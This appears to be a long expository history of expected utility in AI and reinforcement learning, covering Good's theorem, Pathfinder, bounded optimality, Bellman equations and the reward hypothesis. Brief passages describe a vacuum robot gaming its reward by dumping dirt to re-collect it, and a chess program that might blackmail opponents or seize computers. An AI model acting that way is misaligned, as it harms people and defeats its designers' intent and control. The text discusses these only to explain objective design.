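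His assumption that cost and rival bids are independent would be a dangerous one in an auction for oil leases, where all the bidders are estimating the same oil. Howard and Matheson reprint a paper on such auctions by E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell. In their simplest model, a tract is really worth 1, and each company's estimate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, so estimates are right on average. If a company and n rivals all bid their estimates, the average winning bid is

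2(n + 1)/(n + 2)

By one calculation, a company that outbids five rivals for a lease pays 71 per cent too much. Winning is evidence that the company's estimate was too high. At a sale of Alaskan leases in 1969, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. Capen and his colleagues advise companies to bid lower as the number of serious rivals grows.

### Good's theorem

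The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. A bettor can work out the chance that a horse will win from its jockey alone, or from its jockey and much other evidence. If probability is just a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, both figures are correct. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered in a three-page note that free evidence never lowers expected utility.

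Let A* be the best act without further evidence, S₁, S₂ and so on the possible states, and E₁, E₂ and so on the possible results of a free experiment. After result Eₖ the agent will choose the act that is then best, Aₖ. Since A* is still available, Aₖ must be at least as good:

Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | Eₖ)·u(Aₖ, Sᵢ) ≥ Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | Eₖ)·u(A*, Sᵢ)

Multiply both sides by P(Eₖ), the probability of getting that result, and add up over all the results. The left side becomes the expected utility of looking before choosing. On the right, the probabilities of each state given the various results average out to the original P(Sᵢ), which leaves

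Σᵢ P(Sᵢ)·u(A*, Sᵢ)

the expected utility of choosing now. So looking first is at least as good, and it is strictly better unless some single act would be among the best after every possible result. The off-switch game, a later argument that an uncertain machine should let people switch it off, relies on the same inequality.

Others had found this before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, who compared a gambler making repeated bets with more and with less information. Savage included a proof in his 1954 book. Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note published sixty years after his death, gives a proof that can be pictured as a graph of the best expected utility an agent can get against its probability for some proposition. For the driller, the graph is flat at zero up to a probability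 of 0.2, where drilling starts to pay, and then rises in a straight line to 200. Graphs of this kind never bend downwards. A test replaces one probability with several that average out to it, and the average height of the graph at those new probabilities is never below its height at the original one. The driller's first test moves her from 0.3 to either 0.77 or 0.09, on opposite sides of the bend, which raises her expected utility. Her weak test moves her to 0.34 or 0.26, both on the same straight stretch, so her expected utility stays the same. Ramsey assumed that the agent can adjust its action continuously, which makes the graph curve everywhere, so he concluded that any relevant evidence brings some gain.

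In Good's proof, the agent becomes certain of what it has observed. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to an agent that only becomes more or less confident in the evidence, as the driller might after looking at a rock sample in poor light.

### Which of two experiments is better

Agents may rank the same tests differently. The test that always detects oil was worth 21 to the driller and the first test 19.5. If a dry hole cost her $150,000 instead of $50,000, the ranking would reverse, with the first test worth 37.5 and the other 18.

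The statistician David Blackwell worked out in 1951 when one experiment is better than another for everybody. One experiment is a garbling of another, in the term economists now use, if someone could imitate it by taking the other's results and adding random noise, without knowing anything more about the truth. Blackwell's theorem, which he generalised in 1953, is that three statements are equivalent:

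- Every agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its utilities and starting probabilities, does at least as well with experiment A as with experiment B.
- B is a garbling of A.
- Any pattern of behaviour that an agent could achieve by responding to B, meaning the probability of each action in each state, it could also achieve by responding to A.

The driller's weak test is a garbling of her first, because she could reproduce its probabilities by running the first test and then drawing one of 35 numbered tickets. After a positive result, she reports "positive" if the ticket's number is 22 or lower. After a negative result, she reports "positive" if it is 17 or lower. At a site with oil, the report is positive with probability 0.8 × 22/35 + 0.2 × 17/35 = 0.6, and at a dry site with probability 0.1 × 22/35 + 0.9 × 17/35 = 0.5, as in the weak test. No driller could therefore have a reason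 to prefer the weak test at the same price.

Neither of the other two tests is a garbling of the other, so the better choice can depend on the cost of a dry hole. The same is true of most pairs of experiments: neither is a garbling of the other. Blackwell's ordering is therefore partial, and a buyer usually has to know their own utilities to choose.

### When it pays not to know

Good's proof assumes that the agent has a single set of probabilities, that it will respond to the evidence in the best way, and that making the observation changes neither the states nor the payoffs. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted claim that information never hurts "clearly false".

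A test can change the payoffs if other people see it. Suppose the driller must first buy a lease, for which the landowner asks $10,000. Buying it and drilling without a test is worth $25,000 − $10,000 = $15,000. If she could learn for free and in secret whether there was oil, she would buy the lease only when there was, which is worth 0.3 × $190,000 = $57,000. But if the landowner sees her make the test, he can infer the result from her wish to buy, and may raise the price to $190,000. She then makes $10,000 three times in ten, for an average of $3,000. Compared with drilling without a test, the secret test gains her $42,000 on average, while the public one loses her $12,000. Howard noticed that information could leak in a similar way in Joe's story. The stranger does better to offer his answer before the mechanic reports if the car is a peach, and afterwards if it is a lemon. Joe could therefore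 work out the answer from the timing of the offer and pay nothing.

According to Wheeler, Bayesian lore holds that one should never turn down free information, and that apparent exceptions only hide a cost. This fits the lease well, because the test had a price that the driller paid through the landowner. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that assigns several probabilities to the same event. Suppose such an agent judges each act by its lowest expected value across those probabilities, and can win $60 if a fair coin lands heads or lose $40 if it lands tails. The bet has an expected value of $10, so the agent wants it. Someone has also drawn a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Before the agent decides, an assistant offers to announce whether the two results "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

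If they match, the probability of heads becomes the proportion of red balls, and if they don't, it becomes the proportion of black balls. Either proportion could be anything from 0 to 1. Whatever the assistant announces, the worst case is a loss of $40, so the agent will turn the bet down. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to $10 not to hear the announcement.

As with Buchak's cautious gambler, committing to the bet in advance would solve the problem, but only if the agent can hold itself to that commitment. Otherwise, free evidence can leave the agent worse off because of the choice it will make after seeing it, and anyone who wants to keep several probabilities has to accept that such evidence may be worth refusing.

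## 1950–2020: How AI adopted utility as the standard of rational action

A decision analyst could spend weeks helping a manager with one choice, whereas a program that plays chess or steers a robot has to make thousands of choices by itself in the time available. Von Neumann helped found both decision theory and computing, but from the 1950s to the 1980s most researchers in artificial intelligence wrote programs that pursued goals and made little use of utilities or probabilities.

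Game-playing programs were a partial exception. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer might play chess. No machine could follow all of the roughly 10¹²⁰ lines of play to the end, so he proposed looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions reached. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with half a point off for each weak pawn and a tenth of a point added for each legal move. The program subtracts the opponent's total from its own and assumes that each player will choose the moves that lead to their own best score.

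The scores a chess program gives to positions resemble utilities, but the program uses them in place of a calculation it can't finish. Chess also involves no chance, so the scores only have to be ordinal.

Outside games, most programs worked towards a goal, a condition that is either true or false. The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957, compared the present situation with the desired one and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. STRIPS, a planner for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, searched for a sequence of actions that would make its goal true. A goal is equivalent to a utility function that is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and maximising the expectation of that function means maximising the chance of success. But these planners were designed as if every action would work, so they did not calculate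 that chance.

The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda was unusual in giving an artificial agent something to maximise. He imagined a robot that collects uranium on another planet and runs on the fungi it finds there. In *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, Toda and Miyamae worked out decision rules that would give such a robot the highest expected final value, then compared them with how people played the same game. The rules predicted people's choices fairly well. Toda was interested in human psychology and did not build the robot.

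### Good enough

Simon objected to maximising before he wrote any AI programs. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) attacked the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows almost everything relevant, has stable preferences and can calculate which option is best. Real people have neither the information nor the computing power to do this. Simon suggested that they divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory and take the first satisfactory option they find, which he soon named satisficing.

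For example, a man selling his house might accept any offer of at least $15,000. He would presumably rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers arrive one at a time, and waiting is costly. If he knew enough, he could calculate the best cutoff. Suppose that every offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and that waiting for another costs him $1,250. If he could already have r dollars, one more offer would improve on that by an average of

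(20,000 − r)/10,000 × (20,000 − r)/2

where the first fraction is the chance that the offer beats r and the second is the average margin when it does. He should hold out for more as long as this exceeds the cost of waiting, which it does until r reaches 15,000. If waiting cost him only $200, he should hold out for $18,000.

Someone who takes the first good enough offer may be maximising expected value, once the cost of searching is included. Simon's seller, though, doesn't know how likely each offer is. He starts with an aspiration level, raises it if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. He needs no probabilities to do this, but he can end up far from the best cutoff. When the odds are known and the calculation is easy, he would do better to work out the best cutoff directly.

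### Too many numbers

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two founders of the logical approach to AI, argued in 1969 that people seldom have the information needed to assign numerical probabilities. On Savage's view, an expert's degrees of belief could supply these probabilities, but a program might need an enormous number of them.

Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, count the probabilities needed for medical diagnosis. Ten diseases, each present or absent, can occur in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With ten possible findings, the doctor must supply 1,023 probabilities for each combination, more than a million in total. Early programs avoided this by assuming that a patient has exactly one disease and that, given the disease, the presence of one finding doesn't change the probability of another. The doctor then needs to supply only 109 probabilities.

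Critics called this method "idiot's Bayes", although it often worked. In the early 1970s a program by the British surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues correctly diagnosed over 90 per cent of cases of acute abdominal pain, while experienced physicians managed 65 to 80 per cent. Researchers still lost interest, because they doubted that the assumptions would hold in larger areas of medicine and found the results hard to explain to doctors.

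### The hungry monkey

In 1977 two computer scientists used a standard puzzle to show what a planner gains from utilities. A bunch of bananas hangs out of a monkey's reach, and there is a box in the room. A planner whose goal is a fed monkey will find that the monkey should walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb it and eat. With four boxes, the planner can find four plans, but the goal gives it no basis for choosing among them. Eating a single banana also satisfies the goal as fully as eating the whole bunch.

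Feldman and Sproull (1977), in *Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence II*, gave eating a utility of 200, giving up a utility of 0, and every step a cost. With box B, the best of the four, walking costs 13, pushing 36, climbing 20 and eating 5, so the plan is worth 200 − 74 = 126. They then supposed that some boxes are cardboard and will collapse under the monkey. If B is wooden with probability 0.8, the plan is worth

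0.8 × (200 − 5) − 13 − 36 − 20 = 87

because the monkey has to walk, push and climb whether or not the box holds. Box C takes more effort to use, but it would be the better choice if its probability of being wooden were more than 0.11 higher than B's. A planner that has only a goal cannot weigh reliability against effort in this way.

Utilities also help the planner improve a plan. If B collapses, the monkey can clear away the mess and try box C, which is then worth 45. B collapses one time in five, so adding this fallback raises the plan's value by 9, to 96.

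The monkey could instead thump B before pushing it. Suppose thumping takes 10 units of effort and always reveals whether a box is wooden. One time in five, it saves the monkey the 56 units needed to push and climb a cardboard box. The average saving is 11.2 units, so thumping raises the value of the original plan from 87 to 88. Inspecting the box from across the room takes 20 units and gives the right answer nine times in ten. It lowers the value of the plan to 69, so the monkey should skip it. The best combination of tests and fallbacks that Feldman and Sproull found was worth 105.

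A programmer who used goals instead of utilities would need a rule for every combination of circumstances, such as one saying that being fed after a long walk is better than being hungry after a short one, and might have to rewrite many of these rules whenever a new option appeared. Feldman and Sproull accepted that utilities add little when any solution will do, as in a program that only has to find a proof of a theorem.

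They also considered when the monkey should stop planning and act. The plan with one fallback is worth 96, and they calculated that preparing for further failures could not raise its value above 104. Further planning is therefore a waste if the planning itself lowers utility by more than 8. They admitted that this test was crude, since 8 is the most that further planning could add and the likely gain may be much smaller.

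### Rules with numbers attached

By then many AI researchers had found another way to handle uncertainty. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s for diagnosing bacterial infections, used hundreds of rules of the form "if this evidence, then that conclusion". Each rule had a certainty factor between −1 and 1, which measured how much the evidence should lower or raise belief in the conclusion. Experts could write the rules one at a time, and nobody had to estimate how common each disease was.

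Horvitz, Breese and Henrion argued for a return to decision theory in *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence* (1988), and they developed the case against such rules in a 1991 article. One defect is that a system which omits disease frequencies in effect treats all diseases as equally common. Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, can look like mononucleosis, a mild infection, under the microscope. Suppose a feature appears in 80 per cent of Hodgkin's cases and 20 per cent of mononucleosis cases, so it favours Hodgkin's by four to one. If mononucleosis is 20 times as common among the patients, it is still five times as likely as Hodgkin's after the pathologist sees the feature.

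Diagnostic rules also go from symptoms to diseases, but doctors usually find it easier to judge how often a disease produces a symptom. A program that uses probabilities can take that judgement and reverse it with Bayes's rule, as the oil driller's analyst did.

The most serious problem arises when rules interact. In logic, if A implies B and A is true, then B is true, however we learned A and whatever else we know. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, argued that uncertain rules rarely have this property. For example, an expert might write a rule that peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdomen, is evidence of appendicitis. Suppose that a patient has vaginal bleeding, which suggests a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, another cause of peritonitis. The bleeding makes peritonitis more likely but appendicitis less likely,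 because an ectopic pregnancy would explain the peritonitis. A program that follows the rule will instead raise its belief in appendicitis.

### Pathfinder

In the Pathfinder project, which began in 1983, researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California tried several of these methods on the same problem, diagnosing lymph node diseases from tissue under a microscope. There are more than 60 such diseases and over 100 visible features, and general pathologists often get the diagnosis wrong.

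Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, recall that the first version of their expert system used logical rules and annoyed their expert, Bharat Nathwani, with irrelevant questions. They also considered fuzzy decision theory, which is meant for vague terms, but found that experts meant different things by the same words. For one expert, "rare" meant one to five cells of a certain kind in a given area, and for another it meant one to ten. The team asked the experts to agree on definitions instead.

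The next version used a form of Dempster–Shafer theory, in which each piece of evidence gives a degree of support to sets of hypotheses. Nathwani was satisfied with it. Without telling him, the programmers then switched the system to the simple method that critics had called "idiot's Bayes". After a few cases he exclaimed that the diagnoses had become much more accurate. A later formal study confirmed that the simple method's diagnoses agreed with his judgment more closely than those from either Dempster–Shafer or certainty factors.

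The new version also treated the diseases as equally common, so this improvement did not come from knowing how common they were. Heckerman and colleagues traced it to hidden assumptions in the other methods. Those methods required findings to be independent of one another both when a patient has a disease and when the patient does not. But patients without Hodgkin's could have any of about 60 other diseases, and two findings typical of the same few diseases will tend to appear together.

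The team then built a version that included the important dependencies between features. It used a belief network, which is an influence diagram without decisions or utilities. Heckerman and Nathwani (1991), in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*, compared it with the simple version on 53 cases:

| | Simple version | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the system | 16,620 | 74,854 |
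| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Approximate hours to build | 48 | 85 |
| Expert's average rating out of 10 | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses matching the standard | 47 | 50 |
| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The larger network needed fewer numbers from the expert, because he could group diseases when a feature was equally likely in all of them.

A micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death. To measure losses in micromorts, Heckerman and Nathwani needed a utility for every pairing of a true disease with a diagnosis. For serious mistakes, Nathwani imagined that he had the disease and could take a pill that would either cure him or kill him painlessly, and stated the highest risk of death he would accept. For minor mistakes, he stated how much he would pay to avoid them. He would pay $20 to avoid one micromort, so if he would pay $100 to avoid two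 weeks of needless antibiotics, that treatment was as bad as five micromorts. At this rate, the belief network saved each patient about $6,000 worth of risk. It had taken about 40 extra hours to build, so even at $400 an hour it would pay for itself within three cases.

The evidence for those savings is thin. The simple version's entire loss came from six cases and the network's from three. Heckerman and Nathwani's test found an 8 per cent chance that luck alone would produce a larger difference. Nathwani also set the standard himself, by assigning probabilities to the diseases from the same lists of features that the program received. The study shows that a program can reproduce an expert's judgement with reasonable effort, which critics of probability had doubted, but it did not test whether patients lived longer.

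The best diagnosis for Pathfinder to give also depended on whose utilities it used. If mononucleosis has a probability of 0.9 and Hodgkin's 0.1, one patient may want treatment for Hodgkin's at once, while another would rather wait than risk sterility and other cancers from the treatment. Pathfinder's designers therefore had it show the probabilities and suggest what to look at next, but not name a diagnosis. In an informal check, its suggestions hardly changed when the designers replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude scale that gave 1 for correctly calling a disease benign or malignant and 0 for a mistake. In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a version called Intellipath, and about 200 pathologists were using it four years later.

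Pathfinder chose its suggestions by approximating the value of information. With n features still to observe, there are more than 2ⁿ strategies for observing them. The program therefore valued each feature as if the pathologist would diagnose immediately after observing it. This method can miss pairs of features that are useless separately but valuable together. The designers accepted a worse answer to save computing time, and the program did not calculate whether the saving was worthwhile.

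### Thinking as an action

In the late 1980s several researchers proposed that programs should make such choices themselves. I. J. Good had already suggested that a rational person should take into account the time and effort that thinking requires. Eric Horvitz, one of Pathfinder's designers, studied how programs whose answers improve the longer they run should weigh a better answer against the delay. In an emergency, for example, a rough diagnosis now may be worth more than an exact one in ten minutes.

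Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a general account in 1991. They treated each computation as an action that takes time and may change what the agent does next. If a is the action that currently looks best, and b is the one that will look best after the computation, then

value of computation = E[U(b) − U(a)] − cost of time

where E is the expectation over the possible results, and both utilities are the agent's estimates after the computation. Choosing computations in this way is a form of metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning.

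Suppose a dispatch program estimates that one route is worth 80 and another 70. Another second of calculation will change its estimate for the second route to either 90 or 50, with equal probability. If the result is 90, the program will switch and gain 10. Otherwise it will keep its first choice. The expected gain from calculating is therefore ½ × 10 = 5. If the delay reduces the value of either route by 2, the program should still do the calculation. But if the first route were worth 95, neither result could change the choice, and the program should choose that route immediately.

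This looks like a direct answer to Simon, because an agent that accounts for the time it spends searching will often stop at an option merely good enough. However, estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, deciding whether to make that estimate takes another, and so on without end. Russell and Wefald stopped the regress by using quick estimates and looking only one step ahead, as Pathfinder had done. Their methods worked well in game-playing programs, but they don't guarantee that an agent divides its time in the best way.

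Russell and Devika Subramanian suggested in 1995 that the demand for perfect choices was misplaced. A designer can't ask a machine to take the best action every time, but can ask which of the programs that fit on the machine would do best overall. For a machine M, an environment E and a utility function U, the bounded-optimal program is the one that maximises

V(program, M, E, U)

where V is the expected utility of everything the machine does when it runs that program, including any delays.

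Suppose a machine must read the address on each letter before the letter reaches the end of a belt. It has 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, with equal probability, and can't tell which. A quick method takes 0.4 seconds and is right 80 per cent of the time. A careful one takes 0.8 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time, but it finishes in time for only two letters in three, so it sorts 63 per cent correctly. A program that runs the quick method and then the careful one, replacing the first answer if time allows, sorts 85 per cent correctly. If these are the only programs available, the combined program is bounded optimal, although it never calculates the value of its computations. The regress doesn't arise, because the standard measures the program's results.

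Simon might reply that designers usually can't find the best program either, which is true. Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker standard, under which a program need only match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor. But a designer can take the time to compare programs once and then use the best of them millions of times. Bounded optimality also allows satisficing, since a program that takes the first acceptable option may be the best that a small machine can run.

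### The agent in the textbook

Utility became part of the standard account of AI through a textbook, Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. The book organised the field around agents, which perceive their surroundings through sensors and act on them. It defines an ideal rational agent as one that takes whichever action is expected to maximise its performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designer built in.

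This definition concerns what the agent can expect, so bad luck does not make a choice irrational, just as Howard would not blame a careful buyer whose car later broke down. The agent also does not have to calculate anything. Even a thermostat that follows a fixed rule could be rational if the rule always produces the right action.

Russell and Norvig then described increasingly capable designs. A reflex agent responds to what it perceives now, and a more advanced version also keeps track of parts of the world it can't currently see. A goal-based agent considers where its actions will lead, so a taxi-driving program can turn left for one destination and right for another. But many routes reach the same destination, and a utility-based agent can compare them to find which are quicker, safer or cheaper. Utilities are needed when goals conflict, as speed and safety do, and when an agent has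 several goals but can't be certain of achieving any of them. Feldman and Sproull had given the same reasons, and Russell and Norvig now presented them to students as a normal part of designing an agent.

The designer uses the performance measure to judge the agent from outside, while the utility function is part of the agent's program. An agent that maximises expected utility will do well by the measure only if the two agree. The measure itself can also be wrong. Later editions give the example of a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the dirt it picks up. It could score highly by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, so its designer should reward a clean floor instead.

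### The "standard model" and its replacement

In the fourth edition, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig argued that this approach, which they called the standard model, was inadequate. Under the standard model, people give a machine a fixed, fully specified objective, and the machine pursues it. They found the same pattern in control theory, where a controller minimises a cost; in statistics, where a rule minimises a loss; and in economics, where a person maximises utility.

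The model works for chess or for finding the shortest route, because the objective comes with the task. The objective of a self-driving car is much harder to state. The car should arrive safely, but every journey carries some risk, so a car that avoided all risk would never leave the garage. Its designers have to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for progress, and how much the car may inconvenience other drivers. If they get the objective wrong, a more capable machine can do more harm. A chess program that can only choose moves is harmless, but if it could act outside the game and its only objective was to win, it might blackmail its opponent or take over other computers to gain more computing time.

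Russell and Norvig propose that machines should pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has a reason to ask before it acts, to learn from what people do and to let them switch it off. For example, suppose the courier company's dispatch program is uncertain whether the company cares only about average minutes or about meeting the deadline, and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The certain route is worth 0.75 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, while the crossing is worth 0.8 in both. Without asking, the program should take the certain route, which is worth 0.825 on average. If it asks first, it can take the crossing in the first case and the certain route in the second, for an average of 0.85. It should ask as long as asking reduces the company's utility by less than 0.025.

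The program still maximises expected utility, but Russell and Norvig have changed whose utility it is and how much information the program has about it. The calculation also averages two utility scales, one for minutes and one for deadlines, which is justified only if there is some further reason to treat them as comparable.

The proposal also depends on people having objectives that a utility function could represent. Many of Allais's and Ellsberg's subjects made choices that fit no such function, and a machine that learned from them would have to decide which choices were mistakes. If it served several people, it would also have to compare their utilities, which is an old problem.

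## 1957–2026: Reward as utility in machines that learn

A dispatch program can compare routes by expected utility only if someone has supplied the probabilities and utilities, but programs that learn by trial and error start with neither. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies such programs, an agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that scores the latest step. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time.

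The mathematics came from planning problems that Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, worked on in the early 1950s. These problems involve decisions that come in sequence, such as how much stock a shop should order each week. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian decision process*, studied an equation that arose from deciding when to replace industrial equipment. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, takes its name from the paper's title.

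### A robot with two states

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. The model assumes that the present state includes everything about the past that affects the future.

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if its battery is low, return to its base to recharge. The textbook leaves most of the numbers open, so this example assumes that each can earns a reward of 1, and that a search finds six cans on average and a wait brings two. Searching on a high battery leaves it high with probability 0.75 and low otherwise. Searching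 on a low battery leaves it low with probability 0.5. Otherwise the battery runs flat, the robot collects nothing, and someone has to rescue and recharge it, which gives a reward of −3.

Designers usually make later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total that the robot should maximise is the expected value of

R₁ + γ·R₂ + γ²·R₃ + …

Let γ be 0.8. A decision analyst could draw this problem as a tree, but ten steps from a high battery already produce more than 180,000 endpoints. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, avoided the tree with what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision is, the later ones must be the best available from the state it leads to. The robot therefore needs only one number for each state, the value V of being there and acting in the best way from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman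 equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a)·V(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and the sum runs over the states s′ that might come next.

To solve it by hand, guess that the robot should search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. Recharging earns nothing now, so V(low) = 0.8·V(high), and

V(high) = 6 + 0.8 × [0.75·V(high) + 0.25·V(low)] = 6 + 0.76·V(high)

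This gives V(high) = 25 and V(low) = 20. To check the guess, put these values into the equation for every action:

| Battery | Action | Reward now | Discounted value of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | 6 | 19 | 25 |
| High | Wait | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Low | Search | 1.5 | 18 | 19.5 |
| Low | Wait | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| Low | Recharge | 0 | 20 | 20 |

No other action does better in either state, so the guess is right. When the battery is low, the best action is the one with the smallest immediate reward.

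Guessing doesn't work for larger problems. Bellman suggested starting with rough values, putting them into the right-hand side, and using the results as the next set of values. If the robot's values start at zero, those for high and low become 6 and 2, then 10 and 4.8, then 12.96 and 8. Each round cuts the largest error by at least a fifth. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, does something similar without needing the probabilities. The agent keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state.

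### What a discounted sum assumes

For the robot, an outcome is a whole history. Expected utility theory allows any utility to be assigned to each of the 180,000 histories, whereas discounted reward determines all these utilities from seven step rewards and γ.

The discount factor, γ, is part of the goal. If γ were 0.5, the robot would do better to search on a low battery (5.57) than to recharge (5.36), even though half of those searches end in a rescue.

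γ can be interpreted as a chance of survival. A factor of 0.8 gives the same choices as counting rewards in full when the robot's work has a one in five chance of ending for good after each step. Bellman made such a risk explicit in an example where a mining machine can work in either of two gold mines until it breaks. Suppose each mine holds 100 kilos. In the first, the machine survives the day with probability 0.9 and extracts a tenth of the gold, an expected 9 kilos. In the second, it survives with probability 0.5 and extracts four tenths, an expected 20. The owner should divide each mine's expected gain by the chance of losing the machine there. This gives 9/0.1 = 90 for the first mine and 20/0.5 = 40 for the second, so the machine should start in the first, safer mine.

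Economists had been discounting people's future utility since Samuelson proposed the formula in 1937. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple conditions on preferences over an endless future imply a preference for getting good things sooner. In the version by Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, two conditions do most of the work. Trade-offs between the first two periods must not depend on what happens later. Preferences must also be stationary, which means that if two plans start with the same period, removing it and bringing everything else forward doesn't change which plan is better. Together with some technical conditions, these hold exactly when the person ranks plans by

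u(x₁) + ρ·u(x₂) + ρ²·u(x₃) + …

for some discount factor ρ between 0 and 1.

Many people violate stationarity. They would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow, but would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30. The second choice is the first with both payments delayed by 30 days. Someone with these preferences will plan to wait for the £110, then change their mind on day 30 and take the £100.

Koopmans applied his original conditions to every conceivable plan, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded, as Savage's postulates had done. As in Menger's game, unbounded utility can make the total infinite. If utility grows by 30 per cent a period and ρ is 0.8, each term in the sum is 1.04 times the one before, so the total is infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues allow unbounded utility but restrict the theory to plans whose remote future makes little difference. Epstein (1983) extended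 Koopmans's theory to gambles, which it had left out.

### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. The textbook's examples make it look plausible. A robot learning to escape from a maze gets −1 for every step it spends inside, and a chess program gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

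In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to be true. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. If this relation meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, every history has a utility. The reward for a step could then be the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far. But that reward might depend on everything that has already happened, in which case an agent would need a perfect memory to calculate it.

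A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, and it requires a fifth condition. Let t·A be the history that begins with step t and continues as A. For each t there must be a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all continuations A and B

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)·[u(A) − u(B)]

So a shared first step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it must shrink every difference by the same factor. (Bowling and colleagues state this as indifference between certain lotteries, so that it doesn't presuppose utilities.) Rearranging gives

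u(t·A) − γ(t)·u(A) = u(t·B) − γ(t)·u(B)

The left side is therefore the same for every continuation, and we can call it r(t). Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A)

which makes the utility of a history the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had used a weaker condition, that a shared first step never changes the ranking of what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that this leads to the same formula, except that γ(t) may exceed 1.

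Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but adding a constant can. If the designer of the maze adds 2 to every reward, each step inside earns +1 and the best policy is never to leave. The zero point is arbitrary for utilities of whole outcomes but not for rewards, because adding a constant to every reward changes the total more for longer histories.

### Tasks that no reward can express

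Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, looked for goals that would be counterexamples to the hypothesis. They imagined a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice knows which policies she would accept from Bob, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. She wants rewards that make every acceptable policy better than every unacceptable one.

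Suppose a robot walks back and forth between two rooms and checks either the window or the door in each. Alice wants it to check the window in one room and the door in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Write V(WD) for the value of checking the window in the first room and the door in the second, and so on. Each value is the sum of what the robot earns in each room, so

V(WD) + V(DW) = V(WW) + V(DD)

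If both acceptable policies were better than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no rewards can express the task. For the same reason, no rewards can express the instruction "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds suitable rewards for a task or proves that none exist. In tests on random tasks in small environments, nearly every setting included some tasks that no reward could express, and such tasks were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Even when suitable rewards exist, it can be easy to choose the wrong ones. In one grid world, the acceptable policies were extremely cautious near a fire. The obvious rewards, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, trained slightly different behaviour, while the algorithm's rewards trained the intended behaviour.

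The two-room task violates the fifth condition, because the better check in the second room depends on what the robot did in the first. Alice can fix this by recording the robot's last check in the state and rewarding the robot for making a different one. Adding memory in this way works for many such examples, but she has to know what to record, and the extra states make learning harder.

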